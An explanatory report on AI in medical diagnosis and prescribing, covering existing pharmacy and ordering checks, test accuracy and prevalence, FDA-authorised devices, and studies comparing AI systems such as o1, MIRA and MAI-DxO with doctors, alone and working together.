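# AI-Assisted Diagnosis, the Work of Doctors and Pharmacists, and the Case for Human Checks

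## What does AI do in diagnosis and prescribing, and who checks it now?

AI-assisted diagnosis uses artificial intelligence software to help work out what illness a patient has. Related software helps clinicians choose treatments, screens prescriptions for dangerous doses and drug combinations, and in a few pilot schemes issues prescriptions itself. Most of these tools are clinical decision support, meaning software that advises or warns a clinician about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. The usual safety argument for having a person decide is that a doctor or pharmacist can catch the software's mistakes before they reach the patient. The strength of this argument depends on the kind of mistake, what the person checking can see, and the checks that hospitals and pharmacies had before AI.

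### From complaint to medicine

A hypothetical 67-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, comes to a hospital emergency department with a fever and a cough. A doctor takes her history by asking about her symptoms, past illnesses and current medicines, and examines her. The doctor decides what to ask and what to write down. Usually nobody checks this step, though a nurse may have asked some of the same questions when she arrived. If the warfarin isn't mentioned at this step, everyone involved later in her care works from an incomplete list of her medicines.

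The doctor then orders blood tests and a chest X-ray. The laboratory runs quality controls on its machines. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading images, writes the formal report on the X-ray, often after the emergency doctor has looked at it and acted. Two doctors therefore read the image, but perhaps only one considers the diagnosis of pneumonia. A senior doctor will review the diagnosis if the first doctor is a trainee or if the hospital admits the patient, and any doctor would reconsider it if the patient didn't improve, but treatment usually starts without a second person having to agree.

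The same doctor chooses the treatment, ideally together with the patient, and types an order for the antibiotic clarithromycin. More checks apply from this point. The ordering software compares the new drug with the patient's medication list and shows a warning, because clarithromycin can strengthen the effect of warfarin and cause bleeding. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. Such software mostly runs on fixed rules that people wrote, and it is not new. MedPro Group, a malpractice insurer, lists computerised ordering among the safety technologies that many hospitals already have, along with bar-coded administration, automated dispensing cabinets and smart infusion pumps.

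The next step is order review. Before a drug is dispensed, a pharmacist checks the patient's kidney function, allergies and other medicines to judge whether the drug and dose are suitable, and phones the doctor if something is wrong. The 2020 edition of the *ASHP national survey of pharmacy practice in hospital settings*, a survey of US pharmacy directors, found that 92.5% of hospitals had a way for pharmacists to review orders on demand, though only 18.7% of the directors approached had replied. The Institute of Medicine's *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) listed pharmacist review of all orders before the first dose as a recommendation of two national bodies, but graded the evidence for it as "limited".

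Order review can also miss a wrong diagnosis, because the pharmacist works largely from the one the doctor wrote down. If the woman actually has heart failure, the pharmacist may still approve an antibiotic that is suitable for pneumonia and correctly dosed.

A technician or a machine then picks the drug, and someone checks that the dispensed product and label match the prescription, a step called final verification. A pharmacist may do this by eye, or staff may scan a code. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital pharmacies* reports that 73.6% of hospitals use machine-readable codes to verify doses during dispensing. On the ward, a nurse decides whether the dose is still right to give, scans the patient's wristband and the packet, and gives the dose. Afterwards the team watches for side effects and repeats the blood tests. If the woman had gone to a community pharmacy instead, one pharmacist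 might have done both the order review and the final verification within a few minutes, often without her laboratory results. She herself would have been the last person to check the packet.

According to StatPearls' *Medication Dispensing Errors and Prevention*, medication errors are most common at the ordering or prescribing stage, and several of the checks above exist to catch them. Nearly all of those checks concern the drug. If an AI tool suggests a wrong dose, a pharmacist, a rule-based alert and a nurse can each catch the error before it reaches the patient, but the doctor who consulted the tool may be the only check on a wrong diagnosis.

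### Three kinds of AI

An image classifier scores a picture, such as an X-ray, a retinal photograph or a tissue slide, for each finding its developers chose to include. The developers train it on images that experts have labelled, then set a threshold score above which the software raises a flag. Some products also outline or measure the suspicious area. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, and found that quantitative image analysis was the most common application.

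Classifiers miss disease and raise false alarms, and they tend to do both more often when the scanner or the patients differ from those in the training images. They also detect only a narrow range of conditions. A pneumonia classifier gives no warning about a broken rib on the same film, and a doctor who takes the lack of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong has made an error that a more accurate pneumonia classifier would not prevent.

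Risk predictors use values from the patient's record, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and past diagnoses, to estimate the probability of an event within a given period. One example, from the trade news site MedTech Dive, is software that scores the chance of a future cardiovascular event. The typical fault is poor calibration. For example, only 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% might go on to have the event, because the hospital's patients differ from those in the training data or because treatment has since improved. A clinician looking at one case can rarely detect this, since four out of five patients would stay well even if the 20% prediction were accurate. The error becomes visible only when someone compares many predictions with their outcomes.

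A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that can answer questions, summarise records and propose diagnoses or treatments. It accepts almost any text, and many models now accept images too. A doctor could paste in the whole history of the woman with the cough and get a list of possible diagnoses with reasons. A later MedTech Dive article explains that such systems are hard to test because their output can differ from one occasion to the next and can include "hallucinations", false statements that look authentic. They can also omit important facts. A summary of her notes that leaves out the warfarin reads just as smoothly as one that includes it, and only someone who opens the original notes will find the gap.

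Testers can count a single-task classifier's right and wrong answers on a fixed set of images. The range of possible questions and answers for an LLM may be too large to cover this way. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA therefore suggested a "competency-based assessment" for generative AI (AI that produces text or images, including LLMs), borrowing from how the medical profession evaluates physicians through exams, supervision and public reporting.

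### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Two figures describe how accurately a test or reader detects a disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test or reader correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test or reader correctly clears. Neither figure gives the chance that a positive result is correct, because that also depends on prevalence, the share of tested people who have the disease.

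Suppose that a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 people, of whom 10 have the disease.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool raises an alarm | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Tool gives the all-clear | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 alarms are true, or about 8%. The tool wrongly flags just one healthy person in ten, but there are 99 times as many healthy people as ill ones. In a specialist clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the same tool raises 90 true alarms and 90 false ones, so half of its alarms are right. Developers can also change the threshold for raising an alarm. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms.

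In the table, a doctor who reviews all 108 alarms can spare 99 people an unnecessary follow-up, though eleven of every twelve alarms the doctor reviews will be false. The one missed patient is among the 892 people the tool cleared, so a doctor who reviews only the alarms will never find that patient. Someone would have to read all 892 cases to do so, which is most of the work the tool was meant to save.

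### Assistive and autonomous use

Assistive AI produces output that a clinician judges before anything is done for the patient, while the output of autonomous AI takes effect without a clinician judging that case first. The same classifier could be used either way. Its use is assistive if it marks a patch on a patient's X-ray and a radiologist then reads the film, and autonomous if it issues a "normal" report that nobody reads before the patient goes home. In April 2018, the FDA authorised its first autonomous AI diagnostic system, IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina.

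Some products fall between the two. Software that only reorders a radiologist's queue leaves every diagnosis to a person, but a patient it moves to the back waits longer without any clinician having decided that she should. UpDoc, which combines the two differently, is an app that guides adults with type 2 diabetes through changes to their insulin by voice or text. The FDA cleared it on December 23, 2025, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), which cites the agency's database. According to the law firm Steptoe, the LLM handles the conversation, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, and the patient's own doctor defines the treatment plan. By that description, the doctor decides on the plan in advance, and individual adjustments can follow without a new decision from the doctor.

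The FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, treats autonomy as a matter of degree. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper sets out a grid with two dimensions. One is what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own. The other is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. A risk score that only informs a doctor falls at the low end of the first dimension. Covington notes that the paper does not specify how much evidence each region of the grid would require. On its web page for the paper, the FDA stresses that it is for discussion only and is neither guidance nor policy.

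The timing of a review matters as much as whether it happens. From here on, a human check means the review of a particular AI output by a qualified person who can change or stop it. Retrospective review means the review of all or a sample of AI decisions after they have taken effect. Among its options for monitoring devices already in use, the FDA's paper gives the example of independent clinicians reviewing a sample of real inputs and outputs, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market in return for stronger monitoring afterwards.

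Checking the software's output before anyone acts on it can protect the patient being treated. This takes a clinician's time on every case, and it fails if the clinician simply agrees with the software, a tendency called automation bias. Retrospective review comes too late for a patient whose case was misjudged, unless there is still time to call her back. But it can expose a badly calibrated risk score or a run of missed diagnoses among the cleared cases, which a doctor seeing one patient at a time would probably not notice. In some settings, the law determines which of these checks a hospital must have.

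### How widely clinicians use these tools in 2026

The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices it has authorised for sale in the United States. The September 4, 2026 update contained 1,614 entries, with decisions up to June 29, according to IntuitionLabs, a vendor that publishes a guide to the list. Mesko, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counts 1,230 of them in radiology, about three-quarters, and 154 in cardiovascular medicine. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that authorisations averaged 2 a year up to 2015 and 264 a year from 2023 to 2025. They also found that radiology's share of new authorisations fell significantly for the first time, from 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025.

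The FDA's list is a poor guide to what happens in clinics. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency's page for the list, states that it is not comprehensive, because staff identify devices mainly by AI-related terms in their public summaries. An updated version of an old product can count as a new entry. Some 1,553 entries came through the 510(k) route, which requires a maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Mesko notes that this route does not require new clinical trials. An entry therefore does not establish that patients did better with the device or that any hospital bought it. Lee and Youn also distinguish authorization from adoption.

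Almost no devices on the list use LLMs. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI, but UpDoc's maker says its app is the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing LLMs. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the FDA classes UpDoc by its fixed dosing algorithm, since it cleared the app in the same product category as drug dose calculators. Most generative AI products for medicine fall outside the FDA's remit because they stick to administrative work and similar tasks.

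Surveys of clinicians cover some of what the list leaves out. The American Medical Association's (AMA's) *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Of these, 81% were aware of or used AI in their practice, including 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The share who used at least one tool themselves was 72%, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023.

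Much of this use is not directly diagnostic. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%), followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%). Only 17% used AI for "assistive diagnosis", up from 12% in 2024. These categories overlap, though. A doctor who asks an LLM for the current standard of care for pneumonia in a patient on warfarin, and then prescribes accordingly, has had help with a treatment decision, even if the doctor reports it as summarising research. Companies' own figures are higher. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) cites an estimate by OpenEvidence, which sells an AI tool for medical questions, that 40% of US doctors use its product daily. That is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which 39% used any AI to summarise research, and the survey is the safer guide.

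Evidence on pharmacists is much weaker. The Royal College of Pharmacy in Britain surveyed 141 of them in March 2026, with results reported in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Nearly three-quarters of pharmacists concerned about use of AI in practice* (2026). Ninety had used AI at work, most often for administrative tasks. Of these, 33 had used it to check for interactions or contraindications and 32 in clinical decision support. The respondents chose to take part, and 80 worked in hospitals but only three in community pharmacies, so the results are almost no guide to AI use by community pharmacists. In the United States, Managed Healthcare Executive's *Survey of Health-System Pharmacy Directors Has Mixed Message* reports that researchers on the 2024 ASHP hospital survey judged the growth of AI and predictive analytics in pharmacy to be "slower than anticipated".

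## How accurate is AI diagnosis when it works alone?

In the strongest comparisons published in 2026, AI systems working alone named the correct diagnosis more often than doctors given the same cases. The researchers used hospital records, published case reports and simulated patients rather than live consultations. Their results are good evidence that recent LLMs can diagnose a case from its facts, but weaker evidence about accuracy in a clinic, where somebody has to obtain those facts first.

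### OpenAI's o1 on published cases and emergency patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before answering, in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. The paper began as a preprint, a draft released before peer review, and appeared in *Science* in April 2026. OpenAI had released an early version, o1-preview, in September 2024 and the full model that December, so the findings describe AI that was well over a year old at publication.

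In one experiment, researchers gave the AI model o1-preview 143 full cases from the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), a series of difficult cases that doctors use for teaching. They asked it for a differential diagnosis, meaning a ranked list of conditions that could explain the illness. Two doctors scored each list from 0 to 5 on how close it came to the true diagnosis. The correct diagnosis appeared on the list in 78.3% of cases but ranked first in only 52%. No doctors attempted these cases for comparison. Some of the cases may also have been in the model's training data, although its accuracy was not significantly lower on cases published after that data ended (73.5%, against 79.8% for earlier cases).

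Another experiment compared o1 with doctors on real patients. The researchers randomly chose 80 people admitted through the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but could not retrieve the data for one. For each patient, they took text from the record at three points: triage, when a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor; the emergency doctor's assessment; and admission to a ward or intensive care. The model and two experienced internal medicine doctors worked only from this text, and each listed up to five diagnoses.

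Two other doctors had worked out the final diagnosis from the complete record, including later visits. They scored all the lists without knowing which came from AI, and counted a list as correct if it contained the true diagnosis or something very close to it. For about 84% of the lists, they said they couldn't tell whether the list came from AI.

| Point in the visit | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
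|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

Among the 79 patients, o1 led the better doctor by nine patients at triage and three at admission. The table gives the preprint's figures. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports 67% for the model and 55% for physicians in the published version.

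The triage text already included a nurse's presumptive diagnosis, and the later text included the treating doctors' reasoning, so the model was giving a second opinion on work that nurses and doctors had done. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They add that emergency decisions often depend more on how urgently a patient needs treatment and where the patient should go next than on the exact diagnosis. For those decisions, the most important thing is not to overlook a dangerous possibility. In 18 teaching cases, o1-preview's lists included a median of 92% of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, not significantly more than the doctors' lists included.

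### MIRA in a simulated hospital

MIRA, an AI agent that Jakob Kather's team in Dresden described in *Nature* in June 2026, has to collect information for a diagnosis as well as read what others have recorded. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, it can choose from more than 85,000 options across eleven tools to take a history, order blood tests and scans, prescribe drugs or admit the patient. The team tested it on more than 500 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised hospital records. A second AI agent played the patient and answered MIRA's questions from the record.

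Doctors diagnosed 311 of these cases under the same conditions. MIRA matched the recorded diagnosis in 87.8% of them, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists and 71.1% for a mixed group of specialists and trainees. The difference between MIRA and the experienced specialists was about 30 cases.

The test covered only eight categories of disease, whereas a doctor in an emergency department has to consider hundreds. *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), from the team's university, TU Dresden, also reports that MIRA's treatment decisions were safe and followed guidelines. That finding applies only to planned treatments, because the simulation used past cases and no patient received the treatments.

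### How MAI-DxO works through a case

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) also chooses its own questions and tests, but on harder cases. *Science* published the peer-reviewed study on October 22, 2026. An earlier preprint by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, explains the method, which the team tried on 304 NEJM conference cases. Each case runs as follows:

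1. MAI-DxO receives two or three sentences about the patient, typically the age, the main complaint and a finding or two.
2. A single LLM writes the parts of five doctors. One keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses with a probability for each. Another picks up to three tests that would best tell them apart. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little. The last checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.
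3. The exchange ends in one of three actions: asking questions, ordering tests or, if certainty is above a set threshold, giving a final diagnosis.
4. A second LLM, called the Gatekeeper, holds the complete case file and returns only what that question or test would have revealed. If the original case never included the test, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result.
5. MAI-DxO updates its probabilities and begins another round. Once it gives a final diagnosis, a third LLM, the Judge, compares this with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning that treatment would be largely the same.

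One case concerned a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. The team first ran o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with only a simple prompt. It focused on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis after an estimated $3,431 of care. When the same model ran inside MAI-DxO, its first round of output listed poisoning in hospital as a possibility and included a question about hand sanitiser before any test orders. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test supported the diagnosis, and the total cost was $795.

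A complete written vignette would have made this case much easier. The writer of a vignette knows the answer and includes the facts that lead to it, so even mentioning a test for toxic alcohols would be a hint. In the sequential version, the AI sees that result only if it considers poisoning and orders the test. If it never considers the right disease, it may never see the evidence for it. Nori and colleagues saw this in weaker models, which spent less on tests because they considered fewer diseases. The AI also has to decide when it has enough information, since it can give only one final diagnosis.

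Running on o3, the standard version of MAI-DxO was right in 81.9% of cases at an average cost of $4,735. With the simple prompt, o3 was right in 78.6% at an average cost of $7,850. The saving was statistically significant but the gain in accuracy was not, so most of the diagnostic skill probably came from the underlying model, and the five roles mainly reduced the cost. Less capable models gained more accuracy from the roles.

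The doctors in the preprint did far worse, at 19.9%, and the best of them reached 41%. All 21 were generalists, most of them in primary care, and they worked on the 56 newest cases through the same text interface. The researchers barred them from using search engines and other outside sources, because the published answers are online. Few doctors would normally work that way, and a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist.

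The *Science* version dealt with the first of these weaknesses, but the doctors were still generalists. Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that doctors who could use textbooks and internet searches got 36% of the NEJM cases right, compared with 22% for doctors without them. A bdnews24 article, *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026), gives the main results as 83.2% for MAI-DxO and 36.1% for doctors. On a new set of 325 emergency cases from the MIMIC database, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

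The AI led by about 47 percentage points on the NEJM cases and 34 on the emergency cases, while MIRA led experienced specialists by about 10. These studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but the pattern makes sense. NEJM cases come from every branch of medicine and are often rare, so diagnosing them well takes broader knowledge than any single doctor has. A specialist who faces one of eight fairly well-defined groups of disease needs much less breadth.

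### Why the scores may not carry over to the clinic

In all three studies, clinicians had already gathered the facts from patients and recorded them in medical language. According to Nature Asia, MIRA's simulated patient gave answers that matched histories in clinical notes. If nobody had asked the woman with the cough about her medicines, her record would not mention warfarin, and a simulated version of her could not mention it either, however well the AI asked. Real patients also forget things, contradict themselves and misunderstand questions.

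Another problem is that the Gatekeeper has access to the final diagnosis and makes up test results that fit the case, while real tests are sometimes inconclusive or wrong. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged only eight as potentially problematic and found none that gave the diagnosis away, so obvious leaks are unlikely. But the review could not show how well MAI-DxO would perform when a scan was misleading.

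Earlier LLMs did badly even with simulated fact-gathering. *MIMIC-IV-Ext Clinical Decision Making* (Hager, Jungmann and Rueckert, 2024) is a dataset of 2,400 real patients with one of four abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. In the accompanying *Nature Medicine* study, the team tested models built on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The best model diagnosed 73% of patients correctly when it had all the information, compared with 89% for doctors on a sample of the cases. The models did worse when they had to request the tests themselves. They also misread laboratory results, and their diagnosis could change when the same facts came in a different order. MIRA's results, on other cases from the same database, suggest that newer systems have overcome much of this. The study no longer reflects what LLMs can do, but its method of making the AI request each test has become common.

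The choice of cases also affects the scores. Nori and colleagues point out that none of the patients in the NEJM set was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who has none. In a family doctor's surgery, where most coughs are harmless, that false alarm rate could matter more than skill with rare tumours. The newer emergency set is closer to ordinary practice but still selective. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), it includes only patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and leaves out those who went straight to intensive care.

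The recorded diagnoses used for scoring are also uncertain. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13, or 18%. If the unreviewed records contain errors at a similar rate, some correct answers were scored as wrong and some incorrect ones as right. This affects MIRA too, since its team scored it against diagnoses from the same database.

All the emergency patients in these studies also came from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, the source of both the MIMIC-IV records and the 79 patients studied by Brodeur and colleagues. Other hospitals treat different people, use different tests and write notes differently. In one well-known case, a medical prediction tool did much worse in a new place than its maker had reported.

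That tool was a risk predictor for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the records company Epic had supplied to hundreds of US hospitals. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked its scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, about 7% of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83%, so the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct. It scored a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Epic had reported 76% to 83% on this measure.

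Epic's model was a conventional risk predictor, so we can't judge an LLM's accuracy from its failure. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train the new version on data from their own patients. An LLM may handle unfamiliar notes better because it is trained on far more varied text, but only a test on local patients can establish that. Hospitals had used Epic's model for years before an outside team published a test of it on this scale.

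A correct diagnosis also leaves open what to do next, and an answer key cannot always give one plan that is right for every patient with the same disease. In an article for NDTV, Andrew Parsons, a doctor who studies how physicians make such decisions, gives the example of two men of 68 with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Each can have surgery or radiation now, or have regular tests and treat the cancer only if it grows. In a study of more than 82,000 men, fewer than 3 in 100 died of the cancer within 15 years with either approach, though it spread about twice as often in those who were monitored. One man cannot bear to live with an untreated cancer and chooses treatment. The other has advanced heart failure, a greater danger to him, and his doctor recommends monitoring.

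LLMs can do well on written cases about treatment as well as diagnosis. On five cases about management, o1-preview earned a median of 86% of the available points, while doctors using ordinary reference sources had earned 34% in an earlier study. The scoring rubric was based on the consensus of 25 experts, so it could test knowledge of accepted practice but not whether a plan suited a patient's fears or other illnesses. An AI could ask about those too, but none of these experiments tested whether patients would get care that suited them better. Better diagnoses may not be enough to achieve that. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports that in a 2026 trial in Kenya, AI improved diagnoses without significantly reducing treatment failure.

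### How often doctors get it wrong

Doctors make mistakes too, so an imperfect AI could still be an improvement. The best-known estimate for outpatient care comes from Hardeep Singh, Ashley Meyer and Eric Thomas (2014), in *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care*. They calculated that about 5% of US adults, or 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error each year, and that roughly half of these errors could cause harm. They defined an error as a missed opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the evidence available at the time.

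The estimate is rough. It combines three studies in which reviewers read patient records, two of which covered only bowel or lung cancer, and the researchers extrapolated from these to the whole adult population. Reviewers cannot find a mistake that left no trace in the record, which lowers the estimate. But a reviewer who knows that a patient turned out to have cancer may see a warning sign that was much less obvious at the time, which raises it.

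This 5% is also not comparable with the 17% of NEJM cases that MAI-DxO got wrong, so the two figures don't show that doctors are safer. The 5% covers a year of mostly routine care, while the NEJM picks its cases for being difficult, and doctors with reference books got 64% of those wrong. The fairest comparison so far is the Boston emergency experiment, in which o1 and the doctors worked from the same text about randomly chosen patients. At triage, o1's five suggestions missed the diagnosis in about a third of the patients, and the doctors' missed it in about half. This result supports using the AI for second opinions, but it doesn't establish that the hospital would have been safer without the nurses and doctors who wrote the text.

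A better test would have an AI question real patients itself. Microsoft has announced one at Beth Israel Deaconess, in which patients will interact directly with MAI-DxO and its performance will be compared with independent doctors' assessments, according to Libnanews. Microsoft has not yet reported results. The bdnews24 article quotes Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, as expecting major deployments in 2027.

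## Do doctors and patients do better when doctors use AI?

Researchers have tested whether AI assistance improves doctors' answers on written cases, their decisions about real patients, and those patients' health. A gain in one does not guarantee a gain in the next. A doctor who scores higher on written cases with AI advice may ignore such advice during a busy shift. A better decision may not improve a patient's health either. Most patients with a cold, for example, recover whatever the doctor decides. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients.

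### Trials with written cases

The best-known trial tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and is now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual sources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other half had only their usual sources. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

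Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 4 points worse to 8 points better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Surprisingly, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

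Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have prompted GPT-4 badly. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while 29 of the 50 doctors used LLMs less than once a month or had barely tried them. Doctors may also have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions. The trial didn't measure either problem. Comparing medians also makes the AI's lead look more certain than it is, because the researchers ran it only three times on the six cases. Its advantage over the doctors without AI could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The scoring scheme also gave credit for listing evidence for and against a diagnosis, which favors an LLM that writes thorough answers by default.

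If poor prompting was the problem, training should help. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial in Pakistan, seems at first to confirm this. The 58 doctors who completed it had all taken a course in using LLMs. Those with access to GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 71.4%, versus 42.6% for those with only conventional sources. The adjusted gain was 27.5 percentage points (confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2).

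However, the trial did not test the effect of the training. Akhtar (2025) planned at least ten hours of training for every participant when registering the trial in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*. According to LUMS, the Lahore university that led the research, they all had 20. The result therefore shows how access to an LLM affects trained doctors. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to give the same AI to trained and untrained doctors.

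Part of the gain probably came from a low starting point. The Pakistani doctors scored 43% without AI, while the US doctors scored 74% under a similar scoring scheme. The two scores are not strictly comparable, since the cases and graders may have differed. But an LLM can add more when a doctor would otherwise miss over half the points. The newer model may have helped too.

Prof. Valmed, a medical LLM product that can legally be sold in the European Union as a diagnostic aid, did less well in a 2026 trial. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports results from a preprint. The researchers recruited 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists, and gave them three published cases of unusual diseases. One was a 61-year-old man with ringing in his ears, worsening hearing, joint pain and red eyes, who had Cogan syndrome, a rare inflammatory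 disease of the eyes and inner ears.

The doctors' first choice was right in 33.3% of cases with the AI product Prof. Valmed and 35.0% without it. The correct diagnosis was among their top three in 49.2% of cases with it and 39.2% without, but chance could easily explain the difference. The doctors took an average of 94 seconds per case with it and 206 seconds without.

| Trial and AI model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
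|---|---|---|---|
| United States, GPT-4 (median reasoning score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Pakistan, GPT-4o (mean reasoning score) | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above doctors with AI |
| Germany and Norway, Prof. Valmed (first diagnosis correct) | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

In the last row, the doctors had little to gain from following Prof. Valmed because it was no more accurate alone than they were without it. The time saved would be useful in a clinic if accuracy held up there. But after the doctors consulted it, their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose only from 22% to 33%. Such overconfidence may make a doctor slower to order another test or ask a colleague. Doctors in the comparison group were overconfident too, so AI was not the only cause.

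Help with treatment decisions looks somewhat more promising. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial in which 92 US doctors answered open-ended questions about what to do next in five written patient cases. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. The format of an LLM's advice may also matter. It had a large effect on how much doctors gained in a radiology experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, where neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses produced a clear improvement over having no AI.

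### Can a doctor and an AI together beat both?

Doctors with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone in any of the three diagnostic trials. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI, including kinds other than LLMs. According to Hindustan Times, clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the human-AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately, and some did worse. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* also cites the analysis and uses the term "full complementarity" for a team that beats both of its members.

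The two findings are compatible because they use different comparisons. Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of cases, the AI in 85%, and the doctor with the AI in 77%. The doctor has gained seven points, but patients would have had more correct diagnoses if the doctor had accepted every answer from the AI. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software for its doctors would care about the comparison with the doctor alone. The comparison with the AI alone matters more for the safety argument, because a human check that lowers accuracy needs some other justification. For example, the check might prevent the AI's most dangerous errors while introducing a larger number of harmless ones, which an average score cannot show.

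Full complementarity requires the doctor and the AI to make different mistakes, and the doctor to recognise which of them is right. The Pakistani trial provides some evidence that their mistakes differ. LUMS reports that doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, although the AI scored higher on average. Ihsan Qazi, who led the study, said that these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seemed to have missed. A doctor who could identify these cases in advance, and deferred to the AI on the rest, would do better than either the doctor or the AI alone. The doctors who had AI in the trial evidently couldn't do this reliably, because the AI alone still scored 11.5 points higher than they did.

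Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, also pooled the available LLM trials and found that clinicians with an LLM did not always outperform the LLM alone. They found no overall time savings, though only three studies measured this. Clinicians wrote better documents with LLMs, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. Researchers have since tried to improve how doctors and AI work together. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested different workflows in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which the AI's advice contained deliberate errors.

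### Finding polyps during colonoscopy

The benefit is clearer when AI helps a doctor spot something during a procedure. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for small growths called polyps. AI software marks suspicious areas on the live video. Randomised trials, and analyses that pool them, have generally found that doctors using the software detect more adenomas, the main type of polyp that can become cancerous.

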